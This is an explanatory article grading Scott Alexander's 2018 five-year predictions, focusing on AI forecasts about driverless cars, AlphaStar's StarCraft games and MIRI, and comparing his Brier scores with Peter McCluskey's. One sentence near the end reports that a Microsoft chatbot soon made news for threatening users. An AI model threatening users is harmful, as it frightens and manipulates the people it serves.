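# Scott Alexander's 2018 predictions for 2023 and how they were graded

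## What Alexander predicted in February 2018

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who has written about medicine, politics, statistics and artificial intelligence since 2013. He wrote first on the blog Slate Star Codex and from 2021 on its successor, Astral Codex Ten. On 15 February 2018, to mark Slate Star Codex's fifth anniversary, he published 70 predictions about the next five years, each with a probability. Seven of them concern AI. He set 15 February 2023 as the grading date and graded the list that month.

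Around the start of each year since 2014, Alexander had written down predictions for the coming twelve months, usually about a hundred, with a probability for each. He scored them after the year ended. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), which reads his posts aloud, carried his hundred predictions for 2018 on 6 February, nine days before the five-year list. Alexander had dropped the near-certainties he used to repeat every year, such as a 99% chance of no coup in the United States, because he wanted almost all the predictions to be new and uncertain.

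In Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018), Alexander complained about one-year predictions because little changes from one year to the next, and most of what does change is hard to turn into a question with a definite answer. Predicting five years ahead deals with the first problem but probably makes the second worse, since the forecaster has to choose words in 2018 that will still have a clear meaning in 2023.

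### Prose and numbers

The list has fourteen blocks. Alexander begins nearly all of them with a paragraph of prose, often sweeping and sometimes half joking, followed by a handful of numbered predictions with probabilities. The subjects are AI, the European Union, the Middle East, religion, American party politics, the culture wars, health insurance, cryptocurrency, genetics and medicine, space travel, global catastrophes and, at the end, the list itself. Of the 70 predictions, 67 have a yes-or-no answer, and the other three divide the probability among three outcomes.

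Alexander gave his probabilities in multiples of ten, plus 1%, 5% and 95% at the extremes. In the comments he explained his 20% for Donald Trump winning the 2020 election. He saw three reasons Trump might not run (frailty, scandal, anything else) and gave each a 10–15% chance, which left about a 66% chance that Trump would run. If Trump did run, Alexander gave him a 35–40% chance of winning. Multiplying the two gives roughly 25%, which he rounded down to fit his scale. A five-point gap between two of his probabilities may therefore be due only to rounding.

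Readers noticed that the prose was bolder than the predictions listed beneath it. One commenter pointed to the economics section, where Alexander announces an "Ability-To-Circumvent-Regulations Age" but then makes predictions such as an 80% chance that the share of Americans without health insurance will rise, which could happen without any such age. Another commenter defended the format, saying that the prose gives the reasoning and the predictions test whether it was right. That describes the design fairly, but it leaves many flat assertions without probabilities. The AI section has more of these than most.

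### AI at the start of 2018

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In August 2017 an OpenAI bot beat professional players at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. One of Alexander's readers concluded that mastering other games now only required somebody to make the effort. Others replied that the bot had only played one against one, in a simplified version of the game, using one of more than a hundred characters.

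Machine translation was useful but erratic. A commenter who worked on language AI had written a long email to a French cousin with Google Translate, and a bilingual aunt found one grammatical mistake in it. A professional translator entered two nearly identical English instructions about tightening bolts into DeepL, a translation program, and got German sentences that would have a mechanic do different things. Another reader had spent four days training a small neural network on Alexander's essays and the King James Bible, and its output included "So he was randomized and say who is unscience." OpenAI released its first GPT model that June.

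Carmakers, parts suppliers and ride companies had published dates by which their vehicles would drive themselves. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) recalls that he did not believe any of these dates. He responded on 1 January 2018 with his own dated forecasts for self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which extended to 2050, and promised to review them.

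### The AI forecasts

Alexander predicted that AI would produce "various spectacular achievements" and that people would generally refuse to read anything into them. AI would beat people at more and more complicated games, and people would answer that games are nothing like real life. If translation became outstanding, they would decide that language was a formal system that a machine could crack by brute force, without understanding. If AI could produce images and even stories to a prompt, everyone would agree that this had nothing to do with real art. He expected that nothing before 2023 would change anybody's mind.

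He also expected no "Truckpocalypse", or mass replacement of truck drivers by machines. Academics would still debate whether technology was causing unemployment, but there would be no obvious sign of it on a large scale. He predicted that worries about AI safety would occupy about the same share of the public imagination as in 2018.

Alexander added the two "ifs" after publication. Early commenters quoted a version in which AI translation "will become flawless" and AI "will increasingly be able to generate images". Commenters immediately objected to the first claim. One put flawless translation by 2023 at 0.1%, and another asked how Alexander could expect machines to replace practically every translator while doubting that they would replace one truck driver in twenty. He changed "flawless" to "outstanding" with a visible strikethrough and made the sentence conditional without marking the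 change. The sentence about images became conditional too. These edits substantially weakened the predictions, which now committed him only to how people would react and no longer to what the machines would do.

Even the reaction is hard to grade, because people might have good reasons to be unimpressed by an achievement. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who answered the list four days later with their own probabilities, agreed with the forecast about games and thought it was reasonable to be unimpressed, because designers make games simpler than life and most of what could be learned from winning at games had already been learned from Go. The commenter with the French cousin argued similarly about translation. They did not see outstanding translation as a step towards general intelligence, but they would see a score above 95% on a reading test for thirteen-year-olds as one. They gave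 a 95% chance that no AI would manage this by 2023, a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

The unemployment prediction is much harder to prove wrong. Alexander wrote that everyone would tell him he was wrong, that he would be right, and that his critics would be mistaking the effects of other things, such as outsourcing or changes in disability policy, for technological unemployment. A commenter called this being right by definition and asked why those things could not be signs of technological unemployment. The objection seems correct, because a forecaster who rules out contrary evidence beforehand leaves graders little to count against the prediction.

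The numbered items are firmer:

1. An ordinary person can hail a self-driving car in one or more US cities: 80%
2. The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities: 30%
3. Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers: 10%
4. A self-driving car is on sale to ordinary buyers for under $100,000: 30%
5. AI defeats a leading human StarCraft player: 70%
6. MIRI is still in existence in 2023: 80%
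7. AI risk as a field feels more, equally or less widely accepted than in 2018: 50%, 40% and 10%

Four of the seven predictions depend on self-driving vehicles, a term Alexander did not define. One reader thought that a Tesla Model 3 might already count as a self-driving car, which would have settled item 4 on the day Alexander published it. Another replied that the phrase had come to mean a car that needs no attentive human in it. The definition matters a great deal for items 1 and 4, but much less for trucks, because a driver who must stay awake at the wheel still has a job.

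One reader wondered how item 4 could come true without item 2, since the ride service Uber would surely use a self-driving car if one went on sale for under $100,000. Alexander answered that he had not called such a split likely, and that his numbers were consistent with it having no chance. He did not want to be very confident about whether a car would first be sold directly to the public or Uber would first overcome the regulatory and economic obstacles in half of the big cities. Another reader questioned whether 10% was too low for trucks, arguing that motorway driving is easier than city driving and the savings are large, so the truck item should come true if the car items did, unless fleets take a long time to replace.

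StarCraft is a 1998 strategy video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Much of the skill lies in dividing one's attention. Commenters warned that a program could win on speed alone, for instance by scattering its soldiers faster than any human could, so that an artillery shell hits only one of them. Some wanted a cap on the program's actions per minute, which Alexander's prediction does not include.

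MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was among the first organisations to work on keeping smarter-than-human AI from doing harm. One reader found Alexander's 80% chance that it would survive strangely low. Another found the estimate understandable, because the success of neural networks might make MIRI's more theoretical approach look irrelevant to donors, and an organisation that small could fail if a few central people left.

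Item 7 seems to conflict with the prose. Alexander writes that AI safety will hold about the same place in the public imagination, but a few lines later he makes wider acceptance the most likely of his three outcomes and gives no change only 40%. The two are consistent if the prose is about the public and item 7 is about researchers, universities and funders, who could come to accept the field without any change in public opinion. The words "as a field" support this reading, though "widely accepted" counts slightly against it. Alternatively, the prose may overstate what he believed, as it does elsewhere in the list. The first reading is better, but it makes item 7 depend entirely on his own impression in 2023, since he asks only how accepted the field "subjectively feels".

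### How to score a forecast

A single yes-or-no result can't show that a probability was wrong, because a good 80% forecast can still fail. Forecasts are therefore usually checked in large groups for calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 events given an 80% chance should happen.

In his yearly reviews, such as Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, Alexander restates every forecast below 50% as its opposite, so that a 10% forecast that something will happen becomes a 90% forecast that it will not. He then counts how many forecasts were right at each level. For 2020 he got 14 of 22 right at the 80% level, or 64%, a sign of overconfidence. At 70% he got 15 of 21 right, or 71%, which is almost perfect. The five-year list also has six forecasts of 50%, which are useless for this purpose. As he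 conceded in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), the opposite statement would also get 50%, and he could have written down either one.

Calibration has a weakness. Someone who knows that half of all such questions come out "yes" can answer 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated while telling nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards commitment. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

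Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and forecasting 50% for everything scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the 80% forecast, it is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. If something happens to which the forecaster gave 1%, the penalty is 4.61, nearly three times as much as for the failed 80% forecast, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.64 to 0.98. Alexander gave 1% to four items on the five-year list, each of which would incur the 4.61 penalty if it happened: a US state seceding, at least ten members of Congress from outside the two main parties, the substantial overturning of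 *Roe v. Wade*, and a person landing on the Moon.

### Predictions about the list itself

Alexander ended with three forecasts about his own performance, made "just for fun". He gave a 90% chance that he would remember the list and grade it publicly in 2023, and an 80% chance that he would completely miss the most important trend of the five years. He also gave a 95% chance that at least one prediction would be horrendously wrong, as wrong as the old remark that there was a market for only five computers.

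That 95% is higher than his other numbers imply. Twelve of the other yes-or-no predictions are at 95% or above, or at 5% or below. If they were independent, the chance of at least one being wrong would be about 36%, or about 75% with the nine items at 90% or 10% included. They are not really independent, and Alexander's mistakes tend to cluster. He traced most of his misses for 2020 to two surprises, the length of the COVID lockdowns and a dispute with *The New York Times*. Clustering would usually make it more likely that every prediction was right, which widens the gap. Perhaps he would have counted a miss at 70% or 80% as horrendous, was also thinking of what he had written in prose, or did not fully trust his most extreme numbers.

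He invited anyone who disagreed to publish their own probabilities, and declined to bet except at overwhelmingly good odds. After reading the comments, he listed five probabilities he wished he had set differently: 70% instead of 80% for hailing a self-driving car in one city, 90% instead of 80% for MIRI's survival, 30% instead of 20% for Trump in 2020, 10% instead of 5% for a bitcoin price above $100,000, and 5% instead of 10% for a cloned human baby. He left the original figures in the post.

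## How the AI predictions turned out

By 15 February 2023, three of Alexander's six yes-or-no predictions about AI had come true: an ordinary person could hail a driverless car in at least one US city, an AI had beaten professional StarCraft players, and MIRI still existed. The other three, all about self-driving vehicles, had not. All six outcomes were the ones Alexander had considered more likely. These verdicts are based on the public record, not on his own grades, and the StarCraft verdict is open to dispute.

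### Self-driving vehicles

Item 1 came true in Phoenix. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 and reached the city centre in 2022. Brooks recorded driverless rides in San Francisco in May 2022 with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The blog Jabberwocking reported that California's regulators voted three to one in August 2023 to let both companies sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

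The item set a low bar because it asked for only one city and set no minimum area. In June 2021 Alexander linked to a theory about why Waymo had not expanded, which is preserved on the *Waymo* page of an index of his posts. The theory was that the company had solved driving in easy places such as Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, but all the profitable markets were in hard cities. A service in an easy place still counts under the item's terms.

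Another objection is that Waymo's cars are not really "self-driving". Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, reported that workers in the Philippines give guidance to Waymo cars that get stuck. The cars are therefore less independent than their passengers may suppose, but the item still resolves yes because the workers advise the cars rather than drive them.

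Item 2, which predicted that the average person could hail a self-driving car in at least five of the ten largest US cities, failed. In February 2023 only Phoenix qualified. San Francisco also had self-driving taxis, but it is not one of the ten largest cities.

The truck prediction was even further from coming true. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, so 5% of them would be about 100,000 people, and no company was running driverless trucks on anything like that scale.

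An ordinary person also could not buy a self-driving car, in the usual sense of one that needs no attentive human, for under $100,000. Tesla sold a package called Full Self-Driving, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Brooks noted in January 2023 that Tesla's promised robotaxis had not appeared either.

### StarCraft

Alexander's 70% forecast was about an effort already under way. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, announced a StarCraft II project in November 2016, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Alexander wrote only "Starcraft", but excluding the sequel to the 1998 game would be pedantic.

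DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing other versions of itself. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft fan site, this training amounted to around 200 years of play in 14 days. In December 2018 AlphaStar won all five of its games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019 in a live broadcast, in which Komincz beat a new version. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, Newcomb (2019) drew some comfort from that one human victory in eleven games.

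Stokel-Walker (2019) called Wünsch and Komincz "two top-ranked professionals", and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* used similar words. The description fits Wünsch badly. StarCraft has three races with different units, and Wünsch was a professional with the Zerg but had to play the Protoss against AlphaStar. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reports that he rated himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but below professional level. The claim that AlphaStar beat a top player therefore depends on Komincz, who played his own race. One commenter on the fan site's report objected that neither man was close to the best in the world.

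The ten winning versions had an advantage because they could take in the whole map at once, as if zoomed far out, while a human has to move a camera around. DeepMind gave the version that lost to Komincz a more human view. Its loss suggests that the wider view had helped, but Komincz played only one game against it, a version he hadn't played before, and he might have won anyway.

AlphaStar's other advantage was speed. PC Gamer pointed out that it made fewer actions per minute on average than Wünsch. The commenter who thought little of the opponents answered that AlphaStar had "outmuscled" them with accurate bursts of speed. Both can be right, because an average over a whole game can hide a burst during a few seconds of battle. Alexander's readers had expected a machine to win battles this way, through unfair speed instead of strategy.

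DeepMind tightened the limits for a second round of games in July 2019, and the encyclopedia article *AlphaStar (software)* records a judgement that the new limits were "fair". By October AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league in the game's public rankings, above 99.8% of ranked players. Alexander had specified only "a top human player" and set no rules about cameras or speed, so the prediction resolves yes as worded. Someone who took it to mean a world champion on equal terms could reasonably say no.

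Graders of other lists also had trouble with the StarCraft question. Levermore (2023) scored an older set of predictions in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, two weeks after Alexander's deadline, and changed his opinion on StarCraft after reading a comment.

### MIRI and the acceptance of AI risk

MIRI was still operating in February 2023, so item 6 resolves yes, although its leaders had told supporters in late 2020 that the main research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. One of Alexander's readers had identified a similar danger in 2018.

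Item 7 was about whether the field of AI risk felt more, equally or less accepted than in 2018, so strictly only Alexander could answer it. The natural answer is "more", which he had given a 50% chance, since a leading AI company, whatever its motive, now thought the subject deserved a public commitment. Nine days after the deadline, OpenAI published a statement promising greater caution as its systems approached human-level ability. In a reply preserved on the index page *GPT-4*, Alexander compared this to an oil company's promises about the climate, though he found it more believable coming from OpenAI.

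### The unnumbered forecasts

In his prose, Alexander mentioned generating images and stories from a prompt four years before the public had good tools for either. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Alexander deserves some credit, but not much, because he changed the sentence into a conditional after publication and the idea was not his alone. A 2016 survey had already asked 352 AI experts when a machine would write high-school essays, as Alexander later recounted in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

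Alexander made a firmer prediction about how people would react, and it was mostly wrong. He predicted "nobody being willing to say the spectacular achievements signify anything broader". Wales, in *The AI art apocalypse*, illustrated his argument with a picture from the image generator Midjourney and thought it hard to convey how big a deal such tools would be. Current Affairs' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do To Us?* (2022) was sceptical, but it argued against people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon and perhaps cause a catastrophe.

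Alexander expected image generators to improve even after seeing one fail. In June 2022 he tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, and the MetaFilter thread *some of the pictures could only be described as "disastrous"* (2022) quotes his complaint that adding a moose made the entire scene more moose-like. That same month he bet that image generators would learn to put the right elements together by June 2025, and he reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that they had.

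Alexander also argued with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, in a 2022 post that the page *GPT-4* excerpts. He conceded that an AI able to switch between poetry and chess "still seems like a clever parlor trick", almost the phrase he had attributed to other people in 2018. But he thought it might well scale up to something like human intelligence, put his uncertainty close to 50–50, and added that even a trick could replace people at all jobs.

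Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4 he could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. This is much closer to what Peter McCluskey had predicted on his blog, Bayesian Investor, than to what Alexander had. McCluskey expected doubters to concentrate on the machine's dumb mistakes, and only a tiny fraction to ask whether translation tests understanding. The StarCraft argument didn't match Alexander's prediction either, because players on the fan site mostly disputed whether AlphaStar had won fairly and said less about whether games resemble life.

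Alexander also wrote that nothing before 2023 would encourage anyone to change this way of thinking. But two weeks after the deadline, he reported that the expected date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year. This was a large change of opinion, though he thought it went too far.

His forecast about jobs did better. There was no mass replacement of truck drivers, and US unemployment was 3.4% in January 2023, the lowest in over fifty years, so Alexander hardly needed the hedge in his forecast. McCluskey had given a 70% chance to a recession with unemployment above 6%, and expected about half of those commenting on its causes to blame technology. The recession came in 2020, but its obvious cause was a pandemic, and in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) McCluskey admits having been very wrong about that.

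Alexander expected AI safety to hold about the same share of the public imagination as in 2018. Nobody can grade this precisely without a measure, but it was probably still roughly true on the day of the deadline, even though ChatGPT had been out for eleven weeks and Microsoft had just launched a chatbot that would soon make news for threatening users. The prediction was out of date within weeks, as thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and the risks of AI became a regular news topic.

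### The score on six items

McCluskey's probabilities for the same items allow a direct comparison. The last two columns give the squared errors that go into the Brier score.

| Item | Alexander | McCluskey | Outcome | Alexander's error | McCluskey's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in one city | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| In five of the ten largest | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
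| 5% of truck drivers replaced | 10% | 60% | No | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Self-driving car on sale | 30% | 60% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MIRI exists | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Alexander's score of 0.06 is excellent, since lower is better and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Resolving the StarCraft prediction as no would worsen his score to about 0.13. Two items, trucks and cars for sale, account for 0.72 of McCluskey's total error of 1.02. On the other four he and Alexander are almost level, which matches McCluskey's own assessment in Bayesian Investor that he did much worse on those two and that the rest differed little.

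Alexander's probabilities for the six AI predictions add up to exactly three expected successes, and three came true. For the four about self-driving vehicles, the total is 1.5, and one came true. One reader who looked back at the list on its anniversary thought Alexander had been too optimistic about self-driving vehicles, but the evidence for that is weak.

Alexander's good score was partly luck, however. If his probabilities were exactly right and the items independent, his expected Brier score would be about 0.17, and there would be only a one-in-five chance of the likelier outcome happening on every item. McCluskey's probabilities imply an expected score of about 0.20, so the actual score of 0.17 gives no sign of bad calibration.

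The items are also not independent, because four of them depend largely on how fast self-driving technology matured. If driverless vehicles had become widespread by 2023 and all four had come true, Alexander's score would have been 0.33 and McCluskey's 0.14, reversing the ranking. The comparison is therefore close to a single observation, that Alexander was right to doubt that self-driving would spread beyond a few taxi services within five years and McCluskey was too hopeful. It is weak evidence of which of them is generally the better forecaster of AI.

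### Other forecasts, and the taxis of 2026

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was even more hopeful. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self driving car bets* (2023) he recalls that people in technology, academia and the car industry were very sceptical, and that he went on to make a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him. He lost. The first service that might have met the standard was the one in Phoenix in 2022. Losing a dozen bets is less damning than it sounds because they all depended on the same event, and he had put its chance at only about 60%.

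Brooks had leaned toward skepticism, and his predictions did very well compared with the industry's. In a later scorecard, he again showed his slide of the dates by which companies had promised self-driving cars, at least within limited areas. By his count, the companies had missed every date that had passed. But in January 2023 he wrote that he had been too optimistic in places, and that cars, AI and space travel, taken together, would go "even slower than I thought five years ago". For driverless taxis, at least, he should have revised his view toward faster progress.

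Waymo grew slowly at first. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* (2025) found it open to riders in only three cities that January. It covered 315 square miles in Phoenix, 80 in Los Angeles and 55 in San Francisco, and stayed off the freeways. In February 2026 Tangermann counted ten metropolitan areas and several thousand cars. Later that year Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to fourteen cities. When Christiano conceded his bets in 2023, he guessed that ten of the fifty largest cities would have a service in about two and a half years, or around the start of 2026, which looks close to right.

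Waymo's network now includes three of the ten largest US cities: Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Diego. The company had also scheduled Dallas, Houston and San Antonio for 2026. Those three are probably among the fourteen cities in the network, and if so, the total is six and Alexander's second prediction came true about three years after his deadline. New York, Chicago and Philadelphia are harder, partly for legal reasons. *Advancements in Self Driving Cars* stresses that permission depends on the state, not the city.

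The optimistic forecasters were mainly wrong about the date for city taxis. That defence is weaker for the 60% chance McCluskey gave to self-driving trucks and to self-driving cars for sale. Aurora began hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston only in 2025, with a handful of trucks. In May 2025, Streetsblog USA's *Waymo* page still presented privately owned self-driving cars as something to prepare for.

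## How well calibrated the whole list was

Alexander's AI predictions make up only a tenth of the list. The rest were less impressive but still about as accurate as his probabilities implied, apart from one very large error about abortion.

Alexander published his grades on 20 February 2023, five days after the deadline, in a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Roe*. Another page of the same third-party archive, Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Roe vs. Wade*, preserves his verdicts on US politics. He said which predictions had come true, then explained his biggest failure. He counted three of thirteen yes-or-no predictions as having come true: the Democrats won the presidency in 2020, at least one state effectively decriminalized hallucinogens, and the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right.

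Alexander does not seem to have graded himself generously. He decided that political polarization was the same as in 2018, an outcome to which he had given 30%. He had given 50% to "worse", and few readers would have objected to that grade two years after a mob stormed the Capitol. One close call did go his way, when he judged that the gun law Congress passed in June 2022 fell short of the Brady Act, the 1993 law on background checks that he had named as his yardstick.

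Alexander was proudest of having raised the possibility that AI would generate stories and images from a prompt, though he admitted this was "conditional, not strongly asserted". He gave it no probability, so it can't be scored. He was least proud of the *Roe* forecast.

### A calibration table

The table below uses the method of Alexander's yearly reviews, which restates every forecast under 50% as its opposite. It uses his own grades for US politics and the public record for everything else, so he might dispute some of the verdicts. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, he threw out the forecasts he could not decide when he graded his 2019 list. The table likewise leaves out nine forecasts that could not be decided.

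| Stated probability | Items | Left out | Right | Expected | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 4.8 | 88% |
| 70% | 14 | 2 | 8 of 12 | 8.4 | 67% |
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 9 of 12 | 9.6 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 7.2 | 100% |
| 95% | 9 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 7.6 | 100% |
| 99% | 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 4.0 | 75% |

Excluding the 50% predictions, Alexander got 43 of 52 right, and his probabilities implied about 42. His Brier score on all 58 resolved predictions is 0.156, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster using the same probabilities would expect 0.155. The match is partly a coincidence, because good luck on his 60% and 90% predictions offset his miss on *Roe*.

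His misses at 70% were state single-payer health care, rising health costs, a genetic score that predicts a quarter of the variation in intelligence, and the flight of NASA's Orion capsule around the Moon, which he had thought unlikely. At 80%, he was wrong about the uninsured rate, hallucinogens and a new kind of antidepressant. He had given a 20% chance that the US Food and Drug Administration would approve an antidepressant that acts directly on the brain chemical glutamate, but it approved esketamine in 2019.

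These are the nine items left out:

- Growth in sub-Saharan Africa averages above 2.5% (60%). The average is close to the line, and the World Bank's and the International Monetary Fund's figures fall on different sides of it.
- The social justice movement appears less powerful (60%). Alexander named no measure.
- The US intervenes if a Middle Eastern war makes that plausible (70%). It is unclear whether any war met the condition.
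- A country approves psilocybin for general therapeutic use (30%). Australia announced in February 2023 that psychiatrists could prescribe it from July.
- An ordinary person can check a genetic IQ score cheaply (80%). Secular Solstice's *Prediction* points out that a service offering such estimates had already been running for a year and a half when Alexander wrote. Whether what was on offer in 2023 was good or accessible enough is a matter of taste.
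- Somebody edits a baby's genes for a purpose other than preventing a specific high-risk disease (10%). In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins edited to resist HIV, which could fall on either side of that line.
- A bioengineering project kills five people (20%), or five thousand (5%), and Alexander misses the most important trend (80%). All three raise questions about COVID-19.

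He would have 43 right out of 61 if all nine ambiguous items went against him and 52 if they all went his way, while his probabilities implied about 48. The ambiguous items could therefore make him look only somewhat overconfident or underconfident.

### Why the table proves little

The hit rate at the 70% level is based on only twelve resolved items. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, its standard deviation would be the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 12, or about 13 percentage points. Anything from 57% to 83% would be unremarkable, so a hit rate of 67% is consistent with either a good forecaster or a moderately overconfident one.

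The real uncertainty is larger because many of the items overlap. "Republicans win Presidency in 2020: 40%" and "Democrats win Presidency in 2020: 60%" are the same forecast, but the table counts it as two successes. A Trump victory would also be a Republican victory, and a Bitcoin price above $100,000 would also be above $10,000 and $1,000. McCluskey's list has a similar problem. He gave ranges for twelve oil, stock-market and other financial figures, each with 80% confidence, and four of the figures fell outside his ranges. In Bayesian Investor, he attributes all four misses to one mistake, expecting prices to rise by less than 10% over the five years when they rose by 20%.

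Alexander also wrote his own questions. A blogger who reviews his yearly lists has argued that calibration is only a small part of forecasting well, and that no number can measure how good the forecasts are when the forecaster chooses the questions. This is a fair complaint about the highest-confidence predictions here, since it took little insight to give 95% to continued growth in support for gay marriage. Comparing two people on the same questions helps. McCluskey did that and rated himself a bit worse than Alexander overall.

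### Roe v. Wade

Alexander gave a 1% chance that *Roe* would be "substantially overturned". The Supreme Court overturned it on 24 June 2022. This item has a Brier penalty of 0.98, which is 11% of his total across the 58 resolved items, and a logarithmic penalty of 4.61, which is 16% of his total. If he had said 10%, the Brier penalty would have fallen only to 0.81, but the logarithmic penalty would have halved to 2.30.

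If four independent events each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. A result that unlikely suggests overconfidence but does not establish it, because someone who picks the worst of six confidence levels could find one like it by luck up to a fifth of the time.

In the grading post, he explained why he had thought the court was unlikely to overturn *Roe*. It had a 5–4 Republican majority in early 2018, but he did not expect Anthony Kennedy to overturn *Roe*, and John Roberts was a moderate who disliked change. Two more Republican justices would have to join, which required two vacancies and a Republican Senate after the midterm elections. Even then, he expected the court to restrict abortion while keeping "a fig leaf of not having overturned Roe". He also thought all this would take more than five years.

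Alexander was right about the votes needed to overturn *Roe*. Five justices overturned it, two of them appointed after his forecast, and Roberts did not join them. But the steps required do not justify a forecast of 1%. Suppose the chance of getting the two justices was one in three, the chance that the new majority would overturn *Roe* outright was one in three, and the chance that it would do so by 2023 was one in two. The combined probability is between 5% and 6%. Three equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 22% to give 1%. Two vacancies were plausible, since Kennedy was 81 and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal justice, was 84. Only thirteen of Trump's forty-eight months had passed, although Alexander recalled that two appointments were a lot to ask of a "half-over presidential term".

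Readers who discussed the forecast in 2023 were more forgiving. One thought that nobody, not even opponents of abortion, had really expected *Roe* to fall. Another noted that Trump reportedly picked his justices from a list drawn up by people who wanted it overturned, and wondered whether earlier Republican nominees had been chosen the same way and whether party leaders had preferred to leave the issue unresolved. Hindsight affects all these judgements, including the arithmetic above. The best evidence in Alexander's defence is that McCluskey also gave 1%, four days later. This shows that the mistake was common, though McCluskey had already seen Alexander's number.

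By early 2022 Alexander thought the fall of *Roe* much more likely than he had in 2018. According to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Democrats*, he reviewed a list of forecasts by the news site Vox and lowered its 65% chance that *Roe* would fall that year to 60%. His new forecast would receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.51, a ninth of the penalty for the 2018 one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten warned that the question might be hard to settle, since by some standards the court had already overturned *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 ruling that allowed states more restrictions. The court later overturned both rulings, which removed the doubt.

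McCluskey called Alexander's performance on this part of the list "crappy" and thought his own was slightly better. Their Brier scores on the nine yes-or-no items that follow the 2020 election forecasts support both judgments. Alexander scored 0.28 and McCluskey 0.27, where lower is better, and answering 50% to every item would have scored 0.25.

### Health insurance, SpaceX and Bitcoin

Another reason, besides *Roe*, was Alexander's forecast on single-payer health care, in which a public insurer pays everyone's medical bills. He gave a 70% chance that at least one state would approve it, but none did. Vermont had passed such a plan in 2011 and abandoned it in 2014 because of the cost, and Colorado's voters had rejected another by a wide margin in 2016. McCluskey was tempted to go below 60%, which would have been closer to the outcome, but deferred to Alexander, who "probably knows more about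 this than I do".

Alexander also expected the share of Americans without health insurance to rise (80%) and health spending to keep growing as a share of the economy at least as fast as before (70%). The uninsured share fell from 8.5% in 2018 to about 8% in 2022 and 2023, according to the Census Bureau. Health spending jumped to almost a fifth of the economy in 2020, then fell back to roughly its 2018 share. If the three forecasts were independent and well calibrated, the chance of all three failing would be less than 2%.

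These predictions were not independent. The insurance passage in Alexander's Slate Star Codex post begins "As Obamacare collapses", but Obamacare did not collapse. During the pandemic, Congress increased the law's subsidies and paid states extra to keep people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. Alexander could not have foreseen those measures, but he treated the collapse as settled even though Congress had just failed to repeal the law in 2017. He is a doctor, so readers might have expected him to do better on health care than on Saudi Arabia, where his 60% prediction that Mohammed bin Salman would stay in power came true.

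Alexander gave a 50% chance to SpaceX putting its giant BFR rocket into orbit and 50% to SpaceX flying a person around the Moon, but only 30% to NASA sending its Orion capsule around the Moon on the much-delayed Space Launch System. Only the NASA flight happened, in November 2022 and without a crew. SpaceX renamed the BFR Starship and planned a first orbital test for late 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will SpaceX launch Starship into orbit before 1 April 2023?* (2023), but the rocket first flew in April 2023 and exploded. Eight years after making his own forecasts, Brooks wrote that Starship had not yet reached orbit, and that even his predictions about SpaceX, which some might call pessimistic, had been too optimistic.

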